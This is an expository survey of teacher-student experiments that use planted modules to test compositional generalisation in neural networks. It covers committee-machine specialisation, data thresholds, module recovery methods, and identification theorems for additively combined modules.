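# Teacher-student experiments with planted compositional structure as tests of how neural networks generalise

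## Teacher networks with known parts, and the claims they test

Researchers use teacher-student experiments to study how neural networks learn. They build a system, the teacher, that produces the correct answers for a set of inputs, then train a neural network, the student, to reproduce those answers. The student receives only the inputs and answers, but the researchers know exactly how the teacher works and can compare this with what the student has learned.

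Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, trace the method to work in statistical physics in the 1980s and 1990s that treated simple learning machines as disordered physical systems. In the simplest version, both teacher and student are perceptrons, single artificial neurons that multiply each of N input numbers by a weight and add up the results. The researcher draws the teacher's weights w\* and the inputs x at random, and labels each input according to the sum (1/√N) Σ wᵢ\*xᵢ. The student then learns its own weights w from the labelled inputs. Two numbers measure how well the student has learned. The generalisation error is its average error on inputs it has not seen. The overlap, r = (1/N) Σ wᵢwᵢ\*, measures how closely its weights match the teacher's. If both sets of weights have the standard length, r is 1 for a perfect copy and about 0 for an unrelated set. Computing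 the overlap requires knowing w\*. Physicists later extended the comparison to committee machines, small networks with several hidden units.

In more recent experiments, researchers plant a compositional structure in the teacher by building it from a set of parts, called modules, that can combine in many ways. A module might be a weight matrix, a skill, or a function such as sorting a list. The student trains on some combinations of modules and is tested on others, so the test covers new combinations as well as new inputs.

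### A worked example

A simple teacher might have three modules, each a pair of weights: A = (2, 0), B = (0, 3) and C = (1, −1). An input is also a pair of numbers, and the teacher multiplies each number by the matching weight and adds the two products to get its answer. When a task uses two modules, the teacher adds their weight pairs. The student receives the input and a code for the modules in use, such as 110 for A and B.

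| Task | Code | Combined weights | Answer for the input (5, 2) | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | (2, 0) | 10 | training |
| B | 010 | (0, 3) | 6 | training |
| C | 001 | (1, −1) | 3 | training |
| A with B | 110 | (2, 3) | 16 | training |
| A with C | 101 | (3, −1) | 13 | training |
| B with C | 011 | (1, 2) | 9 | test only |

These six tasks form a task family, which is the set of all tasks made by combining up to K of M modules under one fixed rule. Here M is 3, K is 2 and the rule is addition. The pair B with C is a held-out combination because the student is never trained on it. Compositional generalisation means correct performance on held-out combinations of modules that each appeared in training. The student achieves it here if it outputs 9 for the last row and is also right on other inputs for that task.

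A learner could be trained on all the tasks in a family of six, but the number of tasks grows quickly as modules are added. Choosing up to six modules from 32 gives more than 1.1 million different selections, and a learner that needed separate training examples for each would soon run out of data.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, formalise these definitions. They describe a task by a list z of M numbers between 0 and 1, which record how much of each module the task uses. At most K of the numbers are above zero. A composition rule C turns each list into a function from inputs to answers. Different lists must give different functions, and the length of the shortest program for the rule must grow more slowly than exponentially as K rises. Addition meets the length condition because the instruction "add the chosen weights" stays short however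 many modules there are. A rule that looked up an unrelated answer for every combination would fail the length condition, and training on some combinations would not help with the rest.

Their definition of compositional generalisation is also stricter than the everyday one. It requires a set of training tasks, whose size again grows more slowly than exponentially with K, such that any network with the lowest possible error on those tasks also has the lowest possible error on the whole family.

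The choice of training tasks matters even in the tiny example. Suppose the student saw only A with B and A with C. A rival teacher with modules (3, 0), (−1, 3) and (0, −1) would give the same answers on both tasks, because its combined weights are also (2, 3) and (3, −1). But on B with C it would answer −1 for the input (5, 2), where the original teacher answers 9. The student therefore cannot work out from those two tasks which teacher it had. Training on the single modules removes the ambiguity.

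### Fitting, recombining and containing the parts

Three questions about a trained student are easy to confuse: whether it fits the training tasks, whether it solves held-out combinations, and whether it contains the teacher's parts.

Fitting the training tasks requires the least of a student, which could get every training answer right by keeping five unrelated sets of weights, one for each training task in the table. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, warn that a student with more modules than there are training tasks can use a separate module for each task and miss everything the tasks share. Such a student has no basis for answering when it is given the code 011.

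Networks can be much better at fitting examples than at recombining their parts. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024), a review of the debate over compositionality, describes the SCAN benchmark that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018. The teacher is a rule system in which a small grammar generates about 20,000 instructions, such as "walk left", and fixed rules translate each into a sequence of actions. Standard networks performed almost perfectly when Lake and Baroni split the instructions at random into training and test sets. But when the training set contained "jump" only on its own, recurrent networks scored about 1.2% on combinations such as "jump twice".

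A student that solves held-out combinations may still not have learned the modules. If module C in the example were (2, −3), the weights of B and C would add up to (2, 0), the same as A's, and a student could pass the test on B with C by reusing what it had memorised for A. Redhardt and colleagues' condition that different selections give different functions rules this out, but not every benchmark meets it. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, reached 70–100% accuracy on held-out combinations in some settings and almost zero in others. Much of the difference came from held-out combinations that were equivalent to familiar ones, for example because some modules returned their input unchanged.

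Identification means that the student has recovered the teacher's modules, up to changes that leave the student's outputs the same. For example, a student might store (2, 0), (2, 3) and (3, −1), which are A, A plus B and A plus C. It could obtain B or C by subtraction and answer all six tasks correctly. No input would reveal the difference, so requiring the original three pairs would be unreasonable. Researchers instead look for a simple translation between the student's stored values and the teacher's modules. In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, for instance, Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024) measured the angle between the directions their student's modules had learned and the true directions, and found that their training method aligned the two.

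Schug and colleagues treat identifying the teacher's parts as both necessary and sufficient for compositional generalisation, while *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) states that identification alone does not guarantee it. The two works assume different rules of combination. Schug and colleagues use a hyperteacher, which adds weight matrices inside one small network, and any sum of correct matrices is itself correct. In the later work, modules constrain one another, and a new prompt can bring together two modules that never had to agree on a shared value in training. A student may know both and still be unable to fit them together. Identification is therefore sufficient only where the rule of combination is simple and the student has it.

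### Why planted parts are needed

With natural data, a researcher can measure how well a network fits the training set and can try to construct new combinations to test it on. Checking whether the network has learned the parts is much harder, because there is usually no agreed list of them. As Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge, the process that generates real-world data is mostly unknown. If a search inside a language model does not find a linguist's grammatical categories, the model may have no reusable parts, or it may have different ones. It is also hard to show that a combination is new when the training set is a large share of the internet.

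Behaviour alone does not show whether a learner has used compositional rules. Russin and colleagues recount the philosopher Gareth Evans's example of a toy language whose ten names and ten predicates form 100 sentences. One speaker might know the twenty words and a rule for combining them, while another might know 100 separate facts, one for each sentence. Both would understand the whole language. Evans proposed teaching the speaker a sentence with a new name and checking whether the speaker then understood the other sentences with that name, or else examining the speaker's internal states. Teacher-student experiments can do both. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, draw the same distinction for neural networks, which may divide a task into subroutines or match each new input to a learned template.

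Knowledge distillation also uses the terms "teacher" and "student", but with a different meaning. In distillation, an engineer trains a student, usually a smaller model, to imitate a teacher that is itself a trained network, mostly to obtain a cheaper model with similar abilities. Schug and colleagues describe the standard teacher-student setting as one in which a student learns to match a teacher's outputs on inputs from some distribution, and this description would cover distillation too. However, the distillation teacher's parts, if it has any, are as obscure as the student's. The engineer can therefore measure how closely the outputs agree, but can't check the student's internal structure against a known one.

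### The claims under test

The oldest of the claims is that neural networks need built-in structure to recombine what they know. It goes back to 1988, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the movement that proposed neural networks as models of the mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, they argued that thought requires mental representations with a combinatorial syntax and semantics, meaning symbols whose arrangement determines what the whole expresses. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". A system of symbols explains why, since both sentences use the same parts and the same rule. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that a network without such parts would have to learn each sentence separately, and could easily learn one without the other.

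Their argument leaves connectionists with two unattractive options. Networks that fail to recombine known parts are poor models of human thought, and networks that succeed merely implement a symbol system and explain nothing new. Held-out combinations can test the prediction of failure, but judging whether a network merely implements a symbol system requires looking inside it. The philosopher David Chalmers objected that the argument for failure rests on basic features of all neural networks, so it would also apply to those that implement a symbol system. Everyone agrees that a neural network can do this, and such a network would recombine perfectly well.

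Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote about symbols. A later engineering version of their claim holds that a network should have separate components that it can switch on in different combinations. According to *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), such designs rest on an implicit assumption that networks do not become modular by themselves. Schug and colleagues suggest that a network that uses all its weights for every task might have to learn each combination explicitly, even after encountering all the modules. *On the specialization of neural modules* goes further, arguing for "the necessity of modular architectures to achieve systematicity". If the claim is right, an ordinary student in the worked example will master the five training tasks but fail on B with C, while a student with a slot for each module might succeed.

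Others hold that scale and data are enough. Russin and colleagues connect this view with the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, that in areas such as vision and language, networks trained on plenty of data usually find better solutions than engineers can design. Redhardt and colleagues argue that larger networks need not do worse on held-out combinations, even though they have more room to memorise. They reason that the capacity needed to memorise a task family grows exponentially, whereas the number of neurons needed to capture its structure grows only in proportion to the number of modules. For large families, the general solution therefore needs far less capacity. However, the training tasks must cover the family well enough, and adding data that doesn't improve this coverage will not help. Redhardt and colleagues also prove only that the compact solution exists,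 not that training will find it.

A bolder hypothesis, discussed by researchers who study the inner workings of trained networks and by staff at the leading AI companies, is that deep learning is a form of program synthesis. Program synthesis is a search through possible programs for one that explains the data. The hypothesis is modelled on Solomonoff induction, a theory from the 1960s in which an ideal learner considers every program consistent with its observations and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can do this. The standard training method, gradient descent, instead adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error. According to the hypothesis, it reaches similar results by finding simple programs made of reusable parts.

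By "program", proponents of this hypothesis mean a mechanism built from small operations that each act on a few inputs, which makes their claim much stronger than the near-trivial one that networks, like programs, compute functions. Their best-known example is a small transformer that learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It soon memorises the sums in its training set but does no better than chance on the others. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen sums rises abruptly to almost 100%. Around the same time, its weights come to represent the numbers as positions on a circle, so the network can add numbers by adding angles. The memorised table and the circle method fit the training sums equally well, but in this case a penalty on large weights favoured the circle method. Proponents concede that networks this easy to interpret are rare. They also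 lack a precise definition of a program for a system whose weights vary continuously, and an explanation of how gradient descent could search for one so efficiently.

A planted teacher can test this hypothesis to some extent, because the teacher is a short program made of reusable parts and the researcher has its text. High scores on held-out combinations would fit the program-search view, and Redhardt and colleagues suggest that success at scale can count as evidence for a preference for simple solutions. But someone who believes in scale and has no opinion about mechanisms would expect the same scores. To separate the two views, researchers have to look inside the student for the teacher's modules or an equivalent set. If students with ample data and capacity kept solving new combinations by some other means, that would count against the hypothesis. If they did find the modules, that would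 support it for tasks that have a short program behind them, though a planted teacher cannot show how many natural tasks do.

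## Does a student network find its teacher's hidden units?

When physicists moved on from single perceptrons to committee machines, the teacher's hidden units became its planted parts. In the older "hard" committee machine, each hidden unit votes +1 or −1 and the majority decides. The soft committee machine, which physicists took up in the 1990s, replaces the votes with continuous values. Each hidden unit works like a perceptron but passes its weighted sum through a fixed curve, the activation function g, and the network's output is the total over all hidden units. Teacher and student have the same design:

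teacher's answer = g(w₁\*·x) + … + g(w_M\*·x)

student's answer = g(w₁·x) + … + g(w_K·x)

In this section, the teacher has M hidden units and the student has K. The weight vectors w₁\*, …, w_M\* are the teacher's modules. The student specialises if each of its units comes to match one particular teacher unit.

### Measuring the match

A perceptron student and its teacher have a single overlap, but networks with several hidden units have one for each pair of units. R_in = wᵢ·wₙ\* measures how far student unit i points in the direction of teacher unit n. Q_ik = wᵢ·wₖ is the overlap between two student units, and T_nm = wₙ\*·wₘ\* is the overlap between two teacher units.

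The overlaps are enough to calculate the generalisation error. In 1995, Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, used random inputs and the activation function g(x) = erf(x/√2), an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. For many random inputs the sums wᵢ·x and wₙ\*·x follow a joint normal distribution, and the overlaps are its variances and covariances. Half the average squared difference between the two networks' answers is then

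ε = (1/π) [ Σ arcsin( Q_ik / √((1+Q_ii)(1+Q_kk)) ) + Σ arcsin( T_nm / √((1+T_nn)(1+T_mm)) ) − 2 Σ arcsin( R_in / √((1+Q_ii)(1+T_nn)) ) ]

where each sum runs over all pairs of units. The first two sums reflect how much the student's and the teacher's answers vary, and the third reflects how well they agree.

A teacher with two inputs and two hidden units shows what the formula measures. Its weight vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each unit responds to a different input. The teacher outputs 1.37 when the inputs are (1, 1) and 0.95 when they are (2, 0).

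| Student | Weight vectors | Overlaps with the two teacher units | Answer for (1, 1) | Answer for (2, 0) | Error ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights zero | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | all 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Unspecialised | (0.41, 0.41) and (0.41, 0.41) | all 0.41 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 0.012 |
| Specialised | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 with one unit, 0 with the other | 1.37 | 0.95 | 0 |

Each unit of the unspecialised student resembles both teacher units equally. Every Q is 1/3 and every R is 1/√6, or about 0.41, and the formula reduces to (1/π)(π/3 − 4 arcsin ¼), which is about 0.0116. This student responds only to the sum of the two inputs, so it gives the same output for (1, 1) and (2, 0), between the teacher's two outputs. Its error is still only 3.5% of the error with zero weights. Someone who looked only at test scores might think that the student had nearly learned the teacher's rule, although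 none of its units matches a teacher unit.

### Why training stalls

Training tends to get stuck at the unspecialised student in the table. Saad and Solla trained students by gradient descent, using each example only once. With three hidden units in each network, the error fell quickly at first and then stayed almost constant for a long time. During this plateau, every student unit overlapped about equally with every teacher unit. Eventually the student's units began to differ, each came to match a different teacher unit, and the error fell towards zero.

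The plateau comes from a symmetry in the network, whose output stays the same when two hidden units are swapped. The student's random initial weights barely overlap with the teacher's, so at first none of its units corresponds to a particular teacher unit. Every student unit moves towards the average of the teacher's weight vectors, because this reduces the error. Two units with identical weights would receive identical updates and could never separate.

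Once the units reach the average, moving them slightly away from it barely reduces the error. In the two-unit example, the student could shift its weights to (0.42, 0.40) and (0.40, 0.42), but Saad and Solla found that a small shift of this kind leaves the error unchanged to first order. The average is unstable, though, so the tiny differences left over from the random starting weights slowly grow until the units separate. Separation takes longer if the initial differences are smaller, and the time it takes is inversely proportional to the learning rate, the size of each training step. In large networks, the time the differences take to grow also increases in proportion to the number of hidden units.

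Specialisation also depends on the curvature of the activation function. If g were a straight line, the student's output would depend only on the sum of its weight vectors, and two copies of (0.5, 0.5) would reproduce the teacher exactly. *The committee machine* (Aubin, Maillard and colleagues, 2018) shows that linear networks have no specialisation transition. The modules A, B and C in the earlier example were also linear, but they appeared in different tasks, so the student could separate them by subtraction. A committee machine has only one task, so the student has to separate the units by their curved responses.

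### How much data specialisation takes

A second line of research studies how many examples a student needs before it specialises. The student trains on a fixed set of P examples, with random noise added to the training, until its weights settle into a stable distribution. Physicists describe the noise by a temperature, whose inverse is β. Specialised weights give lower error, but there are many more ways to be unspecialised, so with little data the student ends up unspecialised.

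*Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* (Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr, 1998) calculates how much data a student with S-shaped hidden units needs before those units specialise, each matching a different teacher unit. The student and teacher both have N inputs and K hidden units, and the student trains on P examples. The paper measures the amount of data by α = βP/(NK), the number of examples per student weight multiplied by the inverse temperature β. With two hidden units, specialisation begins at α ≈ 23.7 and increases smoothly from zero. The calculation is exact only at very high temperatures, where β is close to zero, so the number of examples needed per weight, 23.7/β, is far larger than 23.7.

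With three or more units, the change is abrupt. In a network with five, a specialised state first becomes possible at α ≈ 44.3 and becomes the preferred one at 46.6, but the unspecialised state remains stable until 62.8. Between the last two values, a student can remain stuck in the unspecialised state even though the specialised one is preferred. This range widens as the number of units, K, grows. For large K, the specialised state is preferred from α ≈ 69, while the unspecialised one persists until α reaches 4πK. Biehl and colleagues attribute the difference to a symmetry that exists only with two units, where exchanging a student unit's overlap with its "own" teacher unit for its overlap with the other one leaves the theory's equations unchanged.

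Modern networks more often use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs zero for negative sums and leaves positive sums unchanged. *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks* (Oostwal, Straat and Biehl, 2019) repeated the high-temperature analysis for ReLU networks and found a continuous transition for every number of hidden units. Past the threshold, two differently specialised states replace the unspecialised one and perform almost equally well, so a ReLU student has no poor state to get trapped in.

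A study from March 2026 removes the restriction to high temperatures. Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, considered networks with very many hidden units, though still far fewer hidden units than inputs. They found that the transition stays continuous at any temperature and occurs when the number of examples per weight reaches

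P/(NK) = 2π/β + (π − 2)/2

As the noise disappears, the first term goes to zero and the threshold falls to about 0.57 examples per weight. A student with 1,000 inputs and 50 hidden units has 50,000 weights, so specialisation would begin at about 28,500 examples. At high temperatures the formula gives βP/(NK) ≈ 2π, or about 6.3, compared with 69 for large networks of S-shaped units. The 1998 figure of 23.7 is for two S-shaped units, so this result doesn't update it. The theory describes where noisy training eventually settles, but not how gradient descent gets there or how long it takes.

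Whether there is a sharp threshold at all depends on how many hidden units the teacher has relative to its inputs. In *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine*, Afanah and Rosenow (2025) found that the threshold near 2π holds when the teacher has far fewer hidden units than inputs. When it had a tenth as many hidden units as inputs, the transition disappeared and the error fell smoothly with more data. Their calculation uses an approximation that becomes inaccurate once students are strongly specialised, but it covers the region around the threshold.

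A student may have enough data to find the teacher's hidden units in principle, but too little for any practical training method to find them. Aubin and colleagues studied the hard committee machine, whose hidden units vote on the output. With two hidden units, the best possible learner specialises at about 2.04 examples per input, and an efficient algorithm, approximate message passing, does as well. With many hidden units, specialisation becomes the best solution at about 7.65 examples per weight, but the algorithm stays on the plateau with an error of about 0.28. Escaping the plateau, like escaping the trap for S-shaped units, takes a number of examples per weight that grows at least in proportion to K, the number of hidden units. Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm does better, though nobody has proved it.

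### Students larger than their teachers

So far, the student and teacher have mostly been the same size. In practice, engineers don't know how many parts the data have, and they usually train a network much larger than it needs to be. In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) therefore studied overparameterised students, which have more hidden units than their teacher. They also added random noise to the teacher's answers.

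Their first students had S-shaped units and, as in a soft committee machine, fixed output weights, so each unit counted equally in the total. Of the student's K units, M specialised, one for each teacher unit, and the surplus units fitted the noise. For small learning rates, the final error is proportional to (K − M) + M/√3. With a two-unit teacher, a student with five units therefore has about 3.6 times the error of a student with two. Goldt and colleagues saw the same pattern when they used images of handwritten digits as inputs. Without noise, the larger students could still learn the teacher perfectly.

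The result reversed when Goldt and colleagues also trained the output weights, and the final error fell as the student grew. In one run with a two-unit teacher and a five-unit student, two student units copied the first teacher unit and three copied the second. The output weights in each group added up to roughly the output weight of the teacher unit they copied, so the student was in effect averaging several noisy estimates of each teacher unit.

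Surplus student units can copy teacher units even when the output weights are not trained. Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021), in *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, kept these weights fixed but scaled down the student's total output to allow for its extra units. All the surplus units then copied teacher units, so that a student with four units and a teacher with two ended up with two copies of each teacher unit. The length of the plateau grew in proportion to the number of student units, because the scaling also reduces the effective learning rate. After specialisation the error fell as a power of the training time, much more slowly than the exponential fall in a student with as many units as the teacher. The teacher had the same kind of structure as in the experiment that left surplus units idle, so the different outcome comes from the scaling factor in the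 student.

ReLU students were harder to interpret. In Goldt and colleagues' experiments with fixed output weights, the units of a larger ReLU student did not match individual teacher units, and each resembled a mixture of them. The researchers explain that a sum of ReLU units is much easier to rewrite with a different number of units than a sum of S-shaped units is. When they trained both layers, the error stayed roughly constant as ReLU students grew, whereas it fell for students with S-shaped units. A ReLU network can therefore reproduce a teacher well without a one-to-one match between their units. This doesn't contradict the 2026 result, which concerns the state that students of the same size as the teacher eventually reach.

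### Recovering the weights with Expand-and-Cluster

Larger students may contain several copies of the teacher's units, mixed with units that do nothing useful. In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024) developed a method for separating the two after training, even when the teacher's size is unknown.

A student with exactly as many hidden units as its teacher usually fails to recover the teacher's weights. Martinelli and colleagues trained 20 students with four hidden units on a teacher with four, and none reached zero error. Such a student has no spare units, so if two of its units settle on the same teacher unit, another teacher unit has no match. Small training steps may not lead out of this dead end without first increasing the error. Each dead end has many equivalent versions because hidden units can be swapped. In a student of minimal size, these dead ends and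 other points where training can stall far outnumber the perfect solutions, but the perfect solutions multiply faster as the student gets wider and eventually become the majority.

How hard the hidden units are to find also depends on the teacher. Physicists usually give the teacher random weight vectors, which are almost at right angles in high dimensions and so easy to tell apart. Martinelli and colleagues made harder teachers, whose units often had parallel weight vectors and divided the inputs into checkerboard-like regions.

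Their method has four steps:

1. Train students of increasing width until one gets close to zero error.
2. Train several students of that width on the teacher's answers, each from different random starting weights.
3. Collect the hidden units of all the students and group those with similar weight vectors. Copies of a teacher unit turn up in student after student, whereas surplus units differ from one student to the next. Discard the small or inconsistent groups and replace each remaining group with a single unit.
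4. Train the resulting small network a little further to correct remaining errors.

The third step relies on a mathematical result that if a student has exactly zero error, each of its units is either a copy of a teacher unit or one of a few redundant types, such as a member of a group of units that cancel each other out. Every teacher unit must therefore appear in the student at least once. Real students only get close to zero error, so the method compares several of them.

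Using students four times as wide as the teacher, Martinelli and colleagues recovered 118 of 150 teachers. The recovered network had exactly the right number of hidden units in 111 of these cases and at most four too many in the other seven. Most failures involved teachers with many hidden units per input, where it was hard to train even wide students to a low enough error.

They also tried the method on teachers that had been trained to classify images. For a teacher with 256 hidden units trained on handwritten digits, the reconstructed network was less than 1% too large and its weight vectors closely matched the originals. For a ReLU teacher trained on small colour photographs, the reconstruction had almost twice as many units as the teacher. The method needs the teacher's numerical outputs, because the most likely class alone carries too little information. It is also limited to small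 networks, because training a large student to near-zero error takes too much computation.

Even a perfect recovery leaves some things undetermined, because different weights can produce identical answers:

- **Order.** Swapping two hidden units changes nothing, so no student can show which teacher unit came "first".
- **Sign.** For an activation function such as tanh, g(−z) = −g(z). Reversing the signs of a unit's input weights and of its output weight leaves its contribution unchanged. ReLU units have a related ambiguity, because a ReLU unit with reversed input weights differs from the original only by a linear term, which other units can supply.
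- **Scale.** A ReLU unit with input weight 2 and output weight 3 gives the same result as one with input weight 1 and output weight 6.

A comparison of a student's hidden units with its teacher's has to ignore differences in order, sign and scale that leave the network's output unchanged. How many of these differences are possible depends on the design. In a soft committee machine with S-shaped units, where the student has as many hidden units as its teacher, the fixed output weights rule out changes of sign and scale, so only the order can differ. A researcher who compared raw weights without allowing for these symmetries could conclude that a student had missed its teacher's units when it had found all of them.

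### Units that are never recombined

In all these experiments, the teacher sums the same hidden units for every input. The tests use new inputs but never new combinations of units, and the student receives no code for which units are in use. Specialisation therefore counts as identifying the teacher's units, but these experiments do not test compositional generalisation.

The two-unit example suggests why it would matter in such a test whether a student is specialised. If the teacher's second unit is switched off, its first unit alone outputs 0 for the input (0, 2). A specialised student could give the same output if its matching unit, or every copy of that unit in a larger student, were also switched off. The unspecialised student would output 0.59 whichever unit was switched off, even though its error on the original task was close to zero.

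## When a student can recover modules that are added together in a teacher's weights

The teacher in the theory of Schug and colleagues is a small two-layer network, much like a committee machine, but its hidden weights change from task to task. It has M modules, each a complete matrix of hidden-layer weights, and the hidden weights for each task are the sum of some of these matrices. The researchers can therefore train a student on some combinations of modules and test it on others.

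A task code z sets how much of each module goes into the sum, with at most K of its M numbers different from zero. The teacher's hidden weights, and its answer to an input x, are

W(z) = z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + … + z_MΘ_M

answer = a · g(W(z)x)

where Θ₁ to Θ_M are the modules, g is the activation function and a is a list of output weights that stays the same for every task. Each row of W(z) holds the weights of one hidden unit. When the teacher combines two modules, it adds the first row of one to the first row of the other, the second row to the second, and so on.

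When a ReLU teacher adds modules together in its weights, their outputs don't generally add up, so a student cannot work out the answers to a combined task by adding up the answers to simpler ones. Suppose that, for some input, a unit's weighted sum is 3 under one module and −2 under another. Separately, the unit outputs 3 and 0, which add up to 3. When the teacher combines the modules, the weighted sum is 1, so the unit outputs 1.

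### What the student has to infer

The student has the same design, with its own modules and output weights. In the earlier example with modules A, B and C, the student received a code such as 110 for the modules in use. Here it receives only inputs and correct answers, so it has to find a suitable code ẑ for each task from the examples. Training alternates between two steps:

1. For each training task in a batch, keep the student's modules fixed and adjust ẑ by gradient descent until the answers fit the examples as well as these modules allow.
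2. Keep the codes fixed and adjust the modules and output weights slightly to reduce the remaining error. Then draw new tasks and start again.

If θ stands for the modules and output weights together, L for the error and D_z for the examples from task z, the objective is

minimise over θ: the average over training tasks of [ min over ẑ of L(ẑ, θ; D_z) ]

The theory assumes unlimited examples. When examples are limited, Schug and colleagues use one set to find the code and another to update the modules, so the modules have to work on inputs that were not used to find the code. This is a form of meta-learning, in which training prepares a network to adapt quickly to new tasks.

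At test time, the student receives examples from a held-out combination and carries out only the first step, so it can change its code but not its modules. If those modules cannot produce the right weights, more examples will not help.

### Six modules in two groups

Suppose the teacher has six modules, and the student trains on the pairs 1–2, 2–3, 4–5 and 5–6, each with many weightings. Every module appears in at least one training task, a condition called compositional support. But a student that answers perfectly on all four pairs can still fail on a task that combines modules 1 and 6.

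The failure comes from the order of the hidden units. As with committee machines, swapping two hidden units doesn't change the output, so the student may store the units in a different order from the teacher. This is harmless if the order is the same in every module. But modules 1, 2 and 3 never appear in the same training task as modules 4, 5 and 6, so the student can use one order for the first group and another for the second.

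The table shows this for a teacher with two ReLU hidden units, whose output weights are both 1. The student has stored modules 4, 5 and 6 with their two units swapped. The input is 1 and −1 in the first two positions and zero elsewhere, so the table lists only the weights on those two positions.

| Task | Network | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 alone | both | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
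| Module 6 alone | teacher | (1, −1) | (1, 2) | 2 |
| Module 6 alone | student | (1, 2) | (1, −1) | 2 |
| Modules 1 and 6 | teacher | (2, −1) | (1, 3) | 3 |
| Modules 1 and 6 | student | (2, 2) | (1, 0) | 1 |

The student's module 6 gives the same answers as the teacher's, but when the student adds module 1 to it, it adds the wrong rows together. A different code could make this one answer right, but for a typical teacher with at least six inputs, no code would make the student right on all inputs. The problem grows with the size of the network. With 16 hidden units, the second group could be in any of about 21 trillion orders, only one of which lines up with the first group.

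Adding a fifth training pair, modules 3 and 4, fixes the problem. A student with mismatched orders would now make errors on a training task, so a student that fits the training tasks perfectly must use one order for all six modules. It then combines modules 1 and 6 correctly, although it never trained on them together. The added pair also gives the tasks connected support, which means that if each module is a dot and a line joins any two modules that share a training task, every dot can be reached from every other by following the lines.

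### When success on training tasks carries over

Schug and colleagues prove two theorems about this setting. The first concerns students that fit their training tasks perfectly, and it rests on these assumptions:

- The training inputs cover the whole input space.
- The student has exactly as many modules and hidden units as the teacher, and there are no more modules than inputs.
- The activation function is ReLU or belongs to a certain class of smooth functions.
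- None of the teacher's output weights is zero, and within each module no two hidden units have weight vectors that lie on the same line.
- The modules stay distinct when one adds up their hidden units. For each module, multiply every hidden unit's weight vector by its output weight and add the results. None of the M vectors produced in this way may be a weighted sum of the others.
- The training tasks form groups, such as "modules 1 and 2", that each come up with a probability above zero. Within a group the code values vary continuously, and the code is never all zeros.
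- The training tasks have compositional and connected support.

If all of this holds and the student has zero error on the training tasks, it can also reach zero error on every other task code, including codes that combine more modules than any training task did.

A second part of the theorem shows that the student needs only d + 1 tasks, drawn at random, from a group of d modules. The student therefore needs three tasks for each pair, and 15 for the five pairs in the example. Linking M modules in a chain takes M − 1 pairs and so 3(M − 1) tasks. For 32 modules, that makes 93 tasks, whereas there are more than 1.1 million ways to choose up to six of the modules.

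One task per pair would be too few. In the earlier example with modules A, B and C, a rival teacher could match the answers on A with B and A with C because each pair was mixed in only one proportion. Several tasks with different proportions of A and B would have separated the two modules.

### What a successful student contains

The second theorem says what the student's modules look like if it can solve every combination. Let Uᵢ be a table of all the weights that belong to the teacher's hidden unit i, with one column per module, so that the unit's weights in task z are Uᵢz. A hat marks the student's version. The student can solve every task if and only if there are an invertible M × M matrix F, a reordering σ of the hidden units and a sign εᵢ = ±1 for each unit such that

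a_σ(i) U_σ(i) = εᵢ âᵢ Ûᵢ F for every hidden unit i

The assumptions about the inputs, activation function and network sizes are the same as before, and all the teacher's output weights must again be nonzero. The other conditions on the teacher are slightly weaker. There must be at least one task code for which no two hidden units have weight vectors on the same line, and some weighted sum of the tables Uᵢ must have M independent columns. For ReLU units, the student's output weights must also have the same signs as the teacher's, and the student may reverse a unit's input weights only if the sum of all the aᵢUᵢ still matches. The order, sign and scale of hidden units are ambiguous, as with committee machines, but the ambiguity from F, which mixes modules, is new.

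Schug and colleagues call this linear identification. The student's modules may be weighted sums of the teacher's, as long as the mixing is the same for every hidden unit. The earlier student that stored A, A plus B and A plus C is a simple example. The matrix F translates between the two sets of codes, ẑ = Fz. Every student module may mix all six teacher modules, so a researcher who expects each one to match a single teacher module could miss a perfect solution.

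This equivalence between solving all the tasks and having the parts depends on the modules being added together. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, modules constrain one another, so a new combination is safe only if training has shown a value that suits all the modules in it. This condition doesn't apply when weight matrices are added. For example, modules 1 and 6 never appear together in training, but the student can still combine them because a chain of shared modules connects them.

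### Why the theorems hold

The proof starts with a single task. If the student and teacher produce the same output for every input, subtracting one network from the other leaves a network that always outputs zero. The output of a ReLU unit has a crease where its weighted sum passes through zero, and units with creases elsewhere can't smooth it out. Every teacher unit must therefore have a student unit with its crease in the same place. Since the networks have the same number of hidden units, the units pair off one to one.

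The next step is to find a common translation between the teacher's code and the student's. For a ReLU network, the output for x minus the output for −x depends only on the sum of all the hidden units' weight vectors, each multiplied by its output weight. This sum is the same whatever order the units are in. Because the modules stay distinct in the sum, it determines the task code, so the student's code must be a fixed linear function of the teacher's, given by the matrix F. The modules must not outnumber the input dimensions, because there cannot be more independent vectors than dimensions.

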